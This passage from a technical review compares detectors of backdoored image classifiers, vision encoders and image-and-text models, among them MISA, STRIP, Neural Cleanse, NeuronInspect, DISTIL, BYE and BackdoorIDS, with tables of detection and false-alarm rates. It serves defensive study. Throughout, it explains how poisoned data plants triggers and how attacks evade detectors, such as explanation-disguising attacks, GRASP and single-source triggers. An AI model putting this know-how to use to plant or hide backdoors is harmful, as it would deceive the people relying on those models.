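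On average across the four datasets, MISA caught 97% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean ones. For dynamic triggers, the averages were 98.7% and 13.8%.

STRIP performed poorly partly because these triggers were more varied than the ones its inventors tested, which were mostly patches. Kiourti and colleagues also found that blending can destroy a trigger, for example when the clean image is white in the same place. On road signs, STRIP flagged almost no clean images although they had set it to flag 1%, so its threshold was stricter than intended.

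The two detectors also ran at very different false positive rates, which favours MISA's detection figures everywhere except on handwritten digits. The area under the curve (AUC) is a fairer measure. It is the chance that a detector scores a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. MISA's AUC was 96% and STRIP's was lower. No threshold brought STRIP's detection rate up to MISA's.

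### Input maps and inner layers

How much attribution maps of the inner layers help depends heavily on the trigger. The next table compares them with maps of the pixels alone.

| Trigger | Pixels only: true / false positive rate | Inner layers: true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 93.55% / 2.92% | 99.37% / 12.08% |
| Patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 74.27% / 2.16% | 94.04% / 13.08% |
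| Patch in the centre | 68.09% / 2.91% | 89.11% / 13.69% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.80% / 1.60% | 97.62% / 13.40% |
| Random noise | 85.42% / 5.31% | 89.27% / 21.63% |
| Instagram filter | 0.34% / 0.60% | 93.98% / 15.37% |
| Smooth pattern | 0% / 0% | 98.84% / 9.31% |
| None (clean models) | – / 2.81% | – / 14.72% |

Pixel maps don't work against Instagram filters and smooth patterns. A filter changes the whole picture, so few pixels stand out, and pasting those few onto another image does not reproduce the filter. But a network that responds to the filter must represent it somewhere, perhaps in a small group of neurons like the ones Gu and colleagues found for their yellow square. Attribution can identify those neurons, and MISA can copy their values into the network as it processes a different image.

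The same ability probably causes many of the false alarms. The inner layers also represent real objects, so copying the strongest features of a clean stop sign into the network's processing of another image may well make it output "stop".

The inner layers may not be worth using if a defender expects only small patches. With 3 × 3 patches, they raise detection by 6 points but false alarms by 9.

Choosing the layer is another problem. On 23 road-sign models, layer 12 alone detected 98.89% of triggered images and flagged 16.02% of clean ones. Layer 1 detected 94.19% but flagged 39.14% of clean images, while layer 20 detected 0.18% and flagged no clean images. Without triggered images, a defender can measure only the false positive rate, which favors layer 20. Scanning every layer avoids the choice, but the false positive rate would be at least as high as layer 1's. The much lower false positive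 rates reported for road signs suggest that the main tests used fewer layers.

### What each stage adds

Kiourti and colleagues removed parts of MISA in turn to see which mattered. They first trained the SVM on raw pixels instead of attribution maps. The table compares this SVM with one trained on pixel maps and with the full method using the same maps.

| Dataset | SVM on raw pixels: true / false positive rate | SVM on maps: true / false positive rate | SVM on maps, then paste test: true / false positive rate |
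|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 65.9% / 100% | 99.5% / 69.6% | 99.6% / 0.9% |
| Clothing | 43.4% / 100% | 97.0% / 60.0% | 96.9% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.3% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96.9% / 0% |
| German road signs | 57.4% / 100% | 98.9% / 46.9% | 86.1% / 2.4% |

The SVM trained on raw pixels did worse than guessing, since it flagged every clean image and missed many of the triggered ones. Attribution maps therefore contain information about the trigger that an SVM cannot get from raw pixels. Even so, the SVM trained on maps flagged between about half and all of the clean images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged every image, so only the paste test separated triggered images from clean ones.

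The SVM alone wrongly flagged an average of about 71% of clean images across all the backdoored models, roughly as expected with ν = 0.7. The paste test cut this rate to between 0.46% and 27.1%, depending on the dataset.

Kiourti and colleagues also tried leaving out the SVM and running the paste test on every image. On 23 road-sign models, the true positive rate rose from 97.8% to 99.4% and the false positive rate from 12.7% to 19.1%. The SVM therefore prevents about a third of the false alarms and saves some time, but with it MISA detects slightly fewer triggers. They say that MISA does not critically depend on the SVM. Most of MISA's accuracy comes from the attribution maps and the paste test, although the one-class classifier is the most distinctive part of the design.

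The last comparison replaced DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM. On one road-sign model with a square trigger, the true positive rate was 70.7% with Grad-CAM and 100% with MISA. This result fits the earlier evidence that Grad-CAM's coarse grid causes problems on small images, but it comes from only one model, and the Grad-CAM version also ran without the SVM.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

How many of MISA's alarms are real depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that carry a trigger.

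Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 has a trigger, and MISA performs at its average for fixed triggers:

| | Inputs | Rate flagged | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 1 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 15.5% | 1,550 |

MISA raises about 1,550 false alarms for each triggered input, or 1,600 for each one it catches. The probability that a given alarm is real is 0.97 / (0.97 + 1,550), or about 0.06%. A person who needed only ten seconds to check each alarm would spend more than four hours to find one trigger.

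STRIP averaged a true positive rate of 58.9% and a false positive rate of 1.35% on the same fixed triggers. At this base rate, it would raise about 135 false alarms for each triggered input, or 230 for each one it detected, and it would miss four triggered inputs in ten. For half of MISA's alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of 1,600, to about 0.01%.

The number of alarms is also a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. With inner layers, MISA flagged 14.72% of images on the four clean models, about the same as on the backdoored ones. At that rate, a car running a clean sign classifier on 30 frames a second would get more than four alarms every second.

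MISA is also slow. It took between 93 and 290 milliseconds per image on a computer with four 2017 graphics cards, about 91 times as long as classifying the image. At 213 milliseconds for a road sign, the camera would record six more frames before the first was checked. Kiourti and colleagues put this ratio at 1.32 for STRIP, which matches a measurement that Gao and colleagues made on a different network with only 10 blends per image, though they used 100 in their detection tests.

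### Adaptive attackers and later work

Kiourti and colleagues discuss an attack that tries to make the maps of triggered images look normal, but they did not test it. They argue that the attacker would have to control the whole training process and add a penalty for high attribution on the trigger, which would slow training drastically. They also expect the attack to have a low ASR, and they expect the paste test to catch any attack that succeeded.

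The first part of this argument is weak because they justify white-box access with outsourced training, where the attacker may well be the company that trains the model and so controls the whole process. Later work also shows that the attack on the maps is feasible. A survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), and a defence paper, *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024), both describe "full disguise" attacks, which change a model's prediction while leaving its explanation unchanged. Such an attack could get past the SVM, and it might also get past the paste test, since MISA uses the map to decide what to cut out.

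STRIP has done better in recent tests than it did in the comparison with MISA. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared seven older defences, not including MISA, on 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Their score combines the fall in ASR with any loss of clean accuracy, so that doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. STRIP had the highest average of the seven, at 0.833, but scored only 0.500 on CIFAR-10 against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. These figures are somewhat generous because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score.

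Their own detector averaged 0.928. It also uses attribution, but to trusted clean examples instead of pixels. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss, a measure of error, on the suspect input and on the trusted examples. If the model processes the suspect input normally, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on the trusted examples. A triggered input relies on a different part of the network, so its loss follows theirs less closely. This method doesn't need to find the trigger in the image, but it takes more computation than detectors that run the model once per input.

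The US intelligence research agency IARPA, which funded MISA, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the team at Boston University, where MISA's lead author worked, later used attribution to decide whether a whole model had a backdoor. Their classifier learned from the attribution maps of both clean and backdoored models, and reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files. Reese and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the baseline, and that the approach may not work for models that locate or outline objects in a picture, because triggers for those models usually do not stand out in the maps.

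## NeuronInspect and later methods that judge the model, not the input

SentiNet and MISA check each input as it arrives. A defender can also check the model itself for a backdoor once, before using it. This check can take hours without delaying driving decisions. However, the defender has only clean images, so they can't look for the trigger in a triggered image's saliency map.

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) argues that a backdoor should be found before the first triggered input arrives, so it looks for traces of the trigger in the saliency maps of clean images. Some newer methods still need triggered data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) finds a backdoor in a network intrusion detector by clustering the contributions of its input features, using samples of which 1% carry the trigger.

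### Neural Cleanse

Huang and colleagues compare their method with Neural Cleanse, in which Wang and colleagues search for the trigger itself. For each class y, they use gradient descent to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class:

minimise over m and d: loss(y, f((1 − m) · x + m · d)) + λ · |m|

The mask m and pattern d are as in the general trigger formula, f gives the model's prediction, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

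For most classes the patch has to be large, because it must hide one object and imitate another, but a patch about the size of the trigger is enough for the target class. In a road-sign model with a white 4 × 4 square as its trigger, the original mask added up to 16, and the search found a mask in the same place that added up to 14.71.

An outlier test then looks for a class with an unusually small patch:

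anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes from their median. Suppose seven classes need patches of 20, 47, 49, 50, 52, 54 and 55 pixels. The median is 50, the distances from it are 30, 3, 1, 0, 2, 4 and 5, and the MAD is 3. The first class has an index of 30 / (1.4826 × 3) = 6.7, and the second has 0.7. Wang and colleagues flag any class that has an index above 2 and needs a patch smaller than the median.

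In tests by Wang and colleagues, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones stayed below 2. But in a model that recognises 1,283 people, they flagged 23 classes that were not targets along with the real one. The search also took 5.2 hours on that model. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early, but they estimate that a full search of a more complicated model could take 17 days.

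### NeuronInspect

Huang and colleagues replace the search with saliency maps. They compute a map of a clean image for every class the model can output. Each map contains the gradient of one class's score with respect to the pixels, so it shows which pixels would raise that score if they changed.

NeuronInspect uses the scores from before the final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities, because a class's probability can rise merely when another class's score falls. It also discards negative gradients at each layer, keeping only influences that raise the score.

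If a network has learned that a yellow square near the bottom of a sign means "speed limit", its "speed limit" score should be sensitive to those pixels even when they show no square. The maps for the target class should therefore highlight one small, compact area, and the area should stay in the same place from image to image. Three formulas measure this:

f_sparse = Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|

f_smooth = Σᵢⱼ |(M ∗ L)ᵢⱼ|

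f_persistent = Σᵢⱼ [T(M₁) ⊕ T(M₂) ⊕ … ⊕ T(Mₖ)]ᵢⱼ

M is the map for one class on one image, and M₁ to Mₖ are the maps for that class on k images. L is the Laplacian filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, and ∗ means sliding the filter over the whole map. T sets each pixel to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match.

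Despite their names, all three features should be low for the target class. Suppose a map has four pixels of brightness 1 and the rest are 0. Then f_sparse is 4 however the pixels are arranged. With the usual four-neighbour filter, f_smooth is 16 if the pixels form a 2 × 2 block and 32 if they are scattered. f_persistent is 0 if the block appears in the same place in the maps of two images, and 8 if the two positions don't overlap.

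The third formula works as intended only for two maps. Chained XORs give 1 wherever an odd number of maps are bright, so three identical maps produce their shared bright area instead of 0.

Huang and colleagues take a weighted sum of the three features, then apply Neural Cleanse's outlier test, which flags only unusually low values. They used weights of 0.1, 1 and 1 for handwritten digits and 1, 1 and 10 for road signs. A defender without a backdoored model for tuning has no obvious way to choose weights for a new dataset.

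### Results against Neural Cleanse

On handwritten digits, NeuronInspect found the target class for triggers from 1 × 1 to 4 × 4 pixels, with anomaly indices between 3.64 and 6.67. On German road signs, Huang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models, one for each combination of two trigger patterns, two positions and five sizes.

| Trigger size | Neural Cleanse: index | Target class found | NeuronInspect: index | Target class found |
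|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 2.43–2.82 | 4 of 4 | 3.04–3.21 | 4 of 4 |
| 8 × 8 | 2.59–2.97 | 4 of 4 | 3.75–4.03 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.11–2.88 | 4 of 4 | 3.79–4.02 | 4 of 4 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.77–2.44 | 1 of 4 | 3.67–3.80 | 4 of 4 |
| 14 × 14 | 1.42–1.89 | 0 of 4 | 3.54–3.66 | 4 of 4 |

Neural Cleanse fails on large triggers because they are not much smaller than the patches needed to make the model predict other classes. For two of the 12 × 12 triggers, it flagged only classes that the backdoor did not target. NeuronInspect does not have to reconstruct the trigger, so trigger size affects it less.

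It was also about ten times faster than Neural Cleanse, taking 54 seconds rather than 557 for the 43 road-sign classes on one graphics card.

The result for a faint trigger is less convincing. When Huang and colleagues blended a pattern into the whole image at 10% strength, NeuronInspect gave an index of 2.24 and Neural Cleanse gave 1.44. NeuronInspect's index is above the threshold, but a clean digit model scored 1.77, so the margin is small. They report only one clean model for each dataset, far too few to estimate a false positive rate.

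Persistence seems to contribute most to detection. On one road-sign model, persistence alone gave an index of 2.9 and flagged the target class, but it also wrongly flagged two others. Neither of the other features found the backdoor alone. Combining the features raised the index to 4.03 and flagged only the target class.

### Counterfactual attributions

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) also uses clean images and computes attributions for classes the model did not predict. But it attributes the score to neurons in the network's second-to-last layer instead of pixels, and it trains a classifier to make the final decision.

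For each class k, they calculate how much each neuron z contributes to the score for that class, averaged over N clean images:

αₖ(z) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Attr(f(xᵢ), k, z)

Attr is an attribution method such as Integrated Gradients. The attribution is "counterfactual" because it explains a prediction the model did not make, such as "speed limit" for a clean stop sign. Sikka and colleagues found that the neurons that respond to a trigger also respond to ordinary features of the target class. These "ghost neurons" therefore have high attributions for that class even without the trigger.

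Sikka and colleagues then force more and more neurons to twice the layer's maximum activation, starting with those with the highest attributions, and measure the model's accuracy on clean images as they go. Accuracy collapses early in a backdoored model, because a few ghost neurons are enough to imitate the trigger, and falls more gradually in a clean one.

The method produces one accuracy curve per class. A second neural network converts each curve into a set of features, keeps the highest value of each feature across all classes, and outputs a score for the whole model. Because it keeps only the highest values, it can handle models with any number of classes.

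### Performance on the TrojAI models

IARPA's TrojAI programme released sets of models for testing backdoor detectors. Each of the first three rounds had 1,000 to 1,104 models that classify artificial traffic signs, half of them backdoored. Round 1 used three network architectures and coloured polygons as triggers. Round 2 used 23 architectures and added Instagram filters as triggers, and some triggers worked on only one or two source classes. Round 3 added adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

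The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cassandra is another trained classifier, whose input is a noise pattern designed to fool the model under test.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Cassandra | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Sikka and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

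Neural Cleanse did much worse than in its original tests. Round 1 models have only five classes, and an outlier is hard to identify among five values. NeuronInspect uses the same outlier test, so it would probably do poorly here too.

Small patterns can also make a clean model mistake one class for another, because the model relies on shortcuts in its training data. Reese and colleagues call these patterns "natural Trojans" and describe a filter, Ex-Ray, that removes many of the resulting false alarms. It checks whether a suspected trigger only reproduces the normal differences between two classes. Adding this filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

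Sikka and colleagues broke down their Round 2 results by trigger. The AUC was 0.83 for polygons but 0.65 for filters. It was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every source class, 0.63 when it worked on two, and 0.55 when it worked on one. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by choosing a trigger that works on a single source class, which also defeats SentiNet.

These figures all come from random splits, with 80% of the models used for training and 10% for testing. The test models had the same mix of triggers and architectures as the training models, so the results do not measure how well the classifier handles an unfamiliar trigger or network. The classifier already performed poorly on familiar filters, so an unfamiliar trigger spread across the image could well be even harder.

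Later TrojAI teams had more success by searching for triggers. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially on larger models. For Rounds 2 and 3, they list AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92 for a team led from Purdue University, and 0.88 and 0.91 for SRI International, where Sikka and colleagues worked.

### DISTIL: reconstructing the trigger with a diffusion model

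Carefully chosen noise will change the output of almost any image classifier, clean or backdoored. A search over pixels can easily find such noise instead of a trigger, and the result then does little to show whether the model has a backdoor.

In 2025, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, in *DISTIL*, addressed this by generating the suspected trigger with a pre-trained diffusion model. Because this model has learned to produce realistic images, it is less likely to return meaningless noise. The classifier under test steers the result over 50 denoising steps. For a given source class and target class, each step centres the next image on:

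μ̃ = μ + Σ · ∇ log [f(target | xₜ) / f(source | xₜ)] + λ₁ · η

Here xₜ is the current image, μ is the diffusion model's estimate of the next image, and Σ is the variance at that step. The gradient term moves the image towards whatever makes the classifier favour the target class over the source class. The last term adds uniform noise η, with strength λ₁, to disrupt patterns that stop working after a tiny change.

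If the classifier assigns the finished pattern δ to the target class with a probability of at least about 95%, DISTIL adds it to clean images from the source class and calculates a score:

score = average over x of [p(target | x + δ) − p(source | x + δ)]

The model's overall score is the highest score for any pair of classes. Mirzaei and colleagues describe DISTIL as "data-free", but this applies only to generating the pattern. Computing the score still requires clean images.

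They tested it on BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and backdoored models, and on TrojAI models. The table shows the percentage of models that each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored. K-Arm is similar to Neural Cleanse but faster, and spends most of its time on the classes where the search is making progress.

| Test | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
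| BackdoorBench road signs: patch trigger | 75.6% | 76.3% | 92.1% |
| BackdoorBench road signs: blended trigger | 64.8% | 73.1% | 91.4% |
| BackdoorBench road signs: input-specific trigger | 51.9% | 57.0% | 91.3% |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| TrojAI Round 3 | 61.4% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| TrojAI Round 4 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| TrojAI Round 11 | 52.9% | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| TrojAI object detection | 51.1% | 46.3% | 63.7% |

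DISTIL's main advantage is on blended and input-specific triggers, which most methods that look for a patch handle poorly. It can detect a model with input-specific triggers without recovering any trigger exactly, as long as the pattern it generates exploits the same weakness. K-Arm was better on some of the early TrojAI rounds, where most triggers are patches.

The diffusion model accounts for much of the improvement. When Mirzaei and colleagues searched over pixels instead, accuracy on Round 11 fell from 80.4% to 57.4%. Removing the added noise lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points on the same round.

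If backdoors are rare, most alarms would again be false. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor and detection were 80% accurate on both clean and backdoored models, only about one alarm in 26 would be real.

Mirzaei and colleagues' object-detection result is even weaker. Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN, a trigger search designed for models that locate objects, averaged 94% accuracy on two TrojAI rounds, including the one Mirzaei and colleagues used.

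Checking every pair of classes is also slow, since 43 road-sign classes make 1,806 pairs. A faster version of DISTIL tests each target class with only the least similar source class, which leaves 43 pairs. In Mirzaei and colleagues' results, this version is 2.3 to 5.6 points less accurate on the TrojAI rounds, although they write that it does not sacrifice accuracy.

A reconstructed trigger can also help repair the model. Mirzaei and colleagues added reconstructed triggers to clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model a little further. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average ASR from about 90% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from about 90% to 88%.

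In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) offer a more visual alternative, an "input-agnostic" saliency map built from gradients over many samples. The map is an image of the patterns that a model associates with a class. In three backdoored models, the maps for the target class contained recognisable traces of the trigger, such as a Nike logo in the map for "castle". They tested only visible triggers, and a person has to look for the trigger in the maps. Each map took about 19 minutes for one standard network, so mapping all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 13 days.

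### The cost of example models

A trained classifier like the one Sikka and colleagues built needs hundreds of example models, and someone has to train them, including the backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, which searches for triggers and then uses a trained classifier to judge them. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models, so a defender with 800 examples would need about 8,000 to gain that much. Training that many may be feasible for small image classifiers, but it is unrealistic for models that take weeks to train.

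The example models also have to resemble the suspect model. One TrojAI object-detection round used two architectures and a single dataset, which the Purdue team say favoured classifiers trained on example models. In a later round with more varied models and data, their own ODSCAN came first, 21.4% ahead of the next entry. Reese and colleagues found that adapting an image detector to language, or to another type of model, took substantial work.

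Transfer is easier between similar tasks. SRI International trained a classifier on the attributions of game-playing agents that had to avoid lava. The classifier detected backdoored agents with an AUC of 99%. Without tuning, it reached 98% on a new version of the game with randomised layouts.

Trigger searches avoid most of this problem, but not always all of it. Mirzaei and colleagues used TrojAI's training models to choose DISTIL's settings, and with fixed settings its accuracy was 2.5 to 7.1 points lower. A search also depends on being able to find the trigger through gradients. The TrojAI teams developed an attack called GRASP that makes the model's output change less sharply around triggered inputs, and it evaded gradient-based searches without weakening the backdoor.

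## BackdoorIDS: detecting a sudden shift of attention as the image is masked

Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect check a model one class at a time, but many systems now start from a pretrained vision encoder, which may have no classes to check. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. Developers usually train encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. A user downloads an encoder and trains a small classifier on its embeddings, or connects it to a language model that describes pictures.

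*BadEncoder* (2021) introduced the first backdoor attack on self-supervised encoders. Classifiers built on the same backdoored encoder for several tasks inherited the backdoor. Users seldom have the encoder's training data, so they can't search it for poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) notes that they can't use most older model scanners either, because those scanners need a list of labels to check.

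*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from NeuronInspect's) checks each image as it arrives. It masks more and more of the image and looks for a sudden jump in the embedding. It needs only the encoder and the image, with no training data, labels or clean examples.

### BYE and concentrated attention

An earlier detector, BYE ("Believe Your Eyes"), looks for attention that concentrates on one spot. In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed it for companies that fine-tune an image-and-text model on a customer's data. The company has the training samples but does not know which ones carry a trigger.

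A transformer divides an image into small squares and represents each as a token. Its attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the output. BYE fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it, and records the attention from the first token of the answer to each image token. It then calculates the entropy of these weights, as STRIP does for class probabilities.

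LLaVA-1.5, one of the models Rong and colleagues tested, has 576 image tokens. The entropy of its attention is ln 576 = 6.36 if attention spreads evenly over all of them, but only ln 4 = 1.39 if it falls evenly on four tokens under a sticker. Rong and colleagues call this drop in entropy "attention collapse".

Only some layers show the collapse clearly. For each layer, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropies of all training samples. It keeps the layers where the gap between the two means is at least 2√(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the curves' standard deviations. It averages each sample's entropy over these layers, splits the averages into two groups in the same way, and removes the low-entropy group. The company then fine-tunes the model again on the remaining samples.

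On a set of science questions with pictures, BYE found 94.69% of the poisoned samples, and 98.82% of the samples it removed were poisoned. The ASR fell from 97.32% to 0.05%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.72% to 89.64%. When Rong and colleagues put several patches in each image to disperse the model's attention, BYE still found 88.56% of the poisoned samples, but about a fifth of the samples it removed were clean.

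All of these triggers were patches. A blended trigger covers every token, so attention need not concentrate on a few of them, and the entropy need not fall. Heatmaps in *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that handle images and text, show attention sharply concentrated on a patch trigger but more spread out for a blended one.

In *TCAP*'s tests, BYE found 96.14% of samples with a patch trigger on the model InternVL2.5, but none with a blended trigger. On another model, LLaVA-NeXT, it found only 7.40% of samples with a patch trigger, so newer models may not show the collapse even for patches. Blended triggers sometimes raised the entropy, which led BYE to discard clean samples and keep poisoned ones. After this filtering, LLaVA-NeXT answered none of the clean science questions correctly and gave the attacker's output for every question with a trigger.

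### Attention hijacking and attention restoration

Huang and colleagues argue that small patch triggers and blended triggers that cover the whole image both draw almost all of the model's attention away from the image's ordinary content. They call this "attention hijacking".

If this is right, covering a few parts of a triggered image should barely change its embedding, because the trigger still determines the result. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger to disable it, attention should return to the ordinary content and the embedding should jump. Huang and colleagues call this return "attention restoration". A clean image has no single feature with so much influence, so its embedding should change gradually as the mask grows.

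The direct evidence for this explanation is limited to example attention maps and plots of embeddings. The detector itself uses only the embeddings, so it does not need attention maps, gradients or access to inner layers. It can therefore also run on convolutional networks, which usually have no attention weights.

### From masked images to clusters

BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels if the image is 224 pixels wide. It covers the patches one by one in random order and saves a copy of the image at every step. It keeps only the first three quarters of these copies, about 192, because even a clean image's embedding shifts sharply when almost nothing remains visible.

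The encoder turns these images into embeddings e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on, where e₀ comes from the unmasked image. BackdoorIDS measures the cosine distance between pairs of embeddings, averages it over all pairs among the first five, and multiplies the average by a scaling parameter s:

dᵢⱼ = 1 − (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (‖eᵢ‖ · ‖eⱼ‖)

radius = s · (average of dᵢⱼ over the first five embeddings)

Huang and colleagues set s to 5 for small convolutional networks and to 50 for encoders trained on very large datasets, whose embeddings change less at each step.

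The last step applies DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, to the whole sequence. A point is a core point if at least five points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within this radius of each other join the same cluster. A cluster can therefore extend across a long chain of embeddings if the chain has no wide gap. BackdoorIDS accepts the image if all its embeddings form one cluster and flags it if there is more than one.

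The next table uses invented distances, with s = 5, and assumes that distances add up along the sequence. For five evenly spaced points, the average distance between pairs is then twice the distance between neighbours.

| | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbours at the start | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Average over the first five | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Radius | 0.04 | 0.01 |
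| Largest gap later in the sequence | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Result | One cluster, accepted | Two clusters, flagged |

The triggered image's embedding hardly moves at first, which makes detection easier because the radius is then small and the later jump easily exceeds it.

DBSCAN can also leave a point outside every cluster, and common implementations give such points a separate label. The published algorithm counts distinct labels, so a few stray embeddings might cause it to flag a clean image.

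### The chance of covering the trigger

The radius would be too large if the mask destroyed the trigger within the first five images. Huang and colleagues calculate the chance of this as 5/256, or about 2%, for a trigger that fills exactly one patch. Strictly, the chance is 4/256, or about 1.6%, because the first image has no mask and so the mask covers only four patches by the fifth.

The triggers in their tests were larger. One was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels on an image 32 pixels wide. Each patch is 2 × 2 pixels, so the square filled 25 patches. There is about a 34% chance that the first four covered patches include at least one of these, but losing one patch in 25 should rarely stop the trigger from working. Huang and colleagues say a trigger fails once the mask covers almost half of it.

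A very small trigger creates the opposite problem. Masking stops with a quarter of the patches still visible, so a one-patch trigger has about a 25% chance of staying uncovered. The embedding would then never jump, and BackdoorIDS would probably miss the image.

### Results for five attack settings

Huang and colleagues compared BackdoorIDS with two other detectors that need no access to the encoder's training data. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first, PatchProcessing. It removes random patches from an image, or shuffles them, and counts how often the predicted label changes. Removing patches often breaks a patch trigger, so the removal test flags images whose label changes often. Shuffling scrambles the object but may leave a blended trigger working, so the shuffling test flags images whose label changes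 very rarely. The defender uses clean images to set the threshold for each test.

In its original tests on vision transformers, PatchProcessing caught 94.89% of patch triggers on road signs, with a false positive rate of 1.22%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the detection rate was similar but the false positive rate was 35%.

The other detector, *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), trains a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings and a few visible patches. If a trigger gives a photograph of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder should produce something unlike the cat. DeDe flags an image when the difference between the original and the reconstruction is more than 1.5 times the average in training. The decoder can learn from public images, but detection may be less accurate. When it was trained on images unlike the encoder's training data, the detection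 rate for the BadCLIP attack fell from 85.0% to 72.1%, and the false positive rate rose from 14.9% to 27.9%.

The next table gives Huang and colleagues' results. BadEncoder, Drupe and BadCLIP use patch triggers, and BadVision uses a blended trigger. Each cell shows the true and false positive rates.

| Attack and test images | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 84.32% / 22.73% | 89.01% / 18.50% | 95.78% / 17.38% |
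| Drupe, German road signs | 74.66% / 25.13% | 69.94% / 20.94% | 82.75% / 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional encoder, ImageNet | 63.11% / 31.84% | 70.20% / 25.26% | 93.08% / 28.38% |
| BadCLIP, transformer encoder, ImageNet | 82.97% / 26.78% | 55.12% / 27.97% | 95.84% / 25.76% |
| BadVision, image captions | 41.00% / 27.54% | 7.00% / 29.68% | 97.00% / 23.78% |

BackdoorIDS had the highest detection rate in every setting and the lowest false positive rate in four of the five. The result for blended triggers comes from a single attack and only 100 triggered images.

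Drupe makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. BackdoorIDS's low detection rate for Drupe overstates the danger, because the trigger often failed on the images that BackdoorIDS missed. The attack succeeded on only 48.98% of those images, compared with 89.51% of the images that BackdoorIDS detected.

### What false alarms cost

Huang and colleagues count every flagged clean image as a classification error, because the user gets no answer for it. The detector then greatly reduces both the ASR and the clean accuracy:

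| Attack | ASR: before / after | Clean accuracy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.48% / 4.53% | 79.11% / 65.69% |
| Drupe | 83.05% / 7.59% | 74.99% / 55.95% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional | 99.61% / 6.92% | 57.48% / 42.49% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 99.99% / 4.12% | 61.39% / 46.92% |

For BadVision, the ASR fell from 99% to 3%, and a caption quality score fell from 85.30 to 68.68. The Drupe accuracy may be too low. Huang and colleagues also report that BackdoorIDS accepted 9,860 of 11,998 clean images, and that the classifier was right on 78.03% of the accepted images, or about 64% of all the clean images.

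With the transformer version of CLIP, BackdoorIDS lowers accuracy from 61.39% to 46.92%, so the user loses almost a quarter of the correct answers. If it flagged correctly and incorrectly classified images at the same rate, accuracy would fall to 61.39% × (1 − 0.2576) = 45.6%, close to the measured value. Most false alarms are therefore on images that the classifier would have got right. ZIP and SampDetox, which regenerate images instead of rejecting them, had slightly higher accuracy (47.54% and 49.34%) but left the ASR at 54.68% and 46.57%.

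Huang and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for the extra security. That may be true for a system that can send flagged images to a person, but only if few images are flagged. In this test, five alarms in six were false even though 5% of the images carried a trigger, far more than a user would normally expect.

### Attacks that BackdoorIDS misses

Later in 2026 the same team tested BackdoorIDS on more attacks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, found several that it mostly or completely missed:

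| Attack | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
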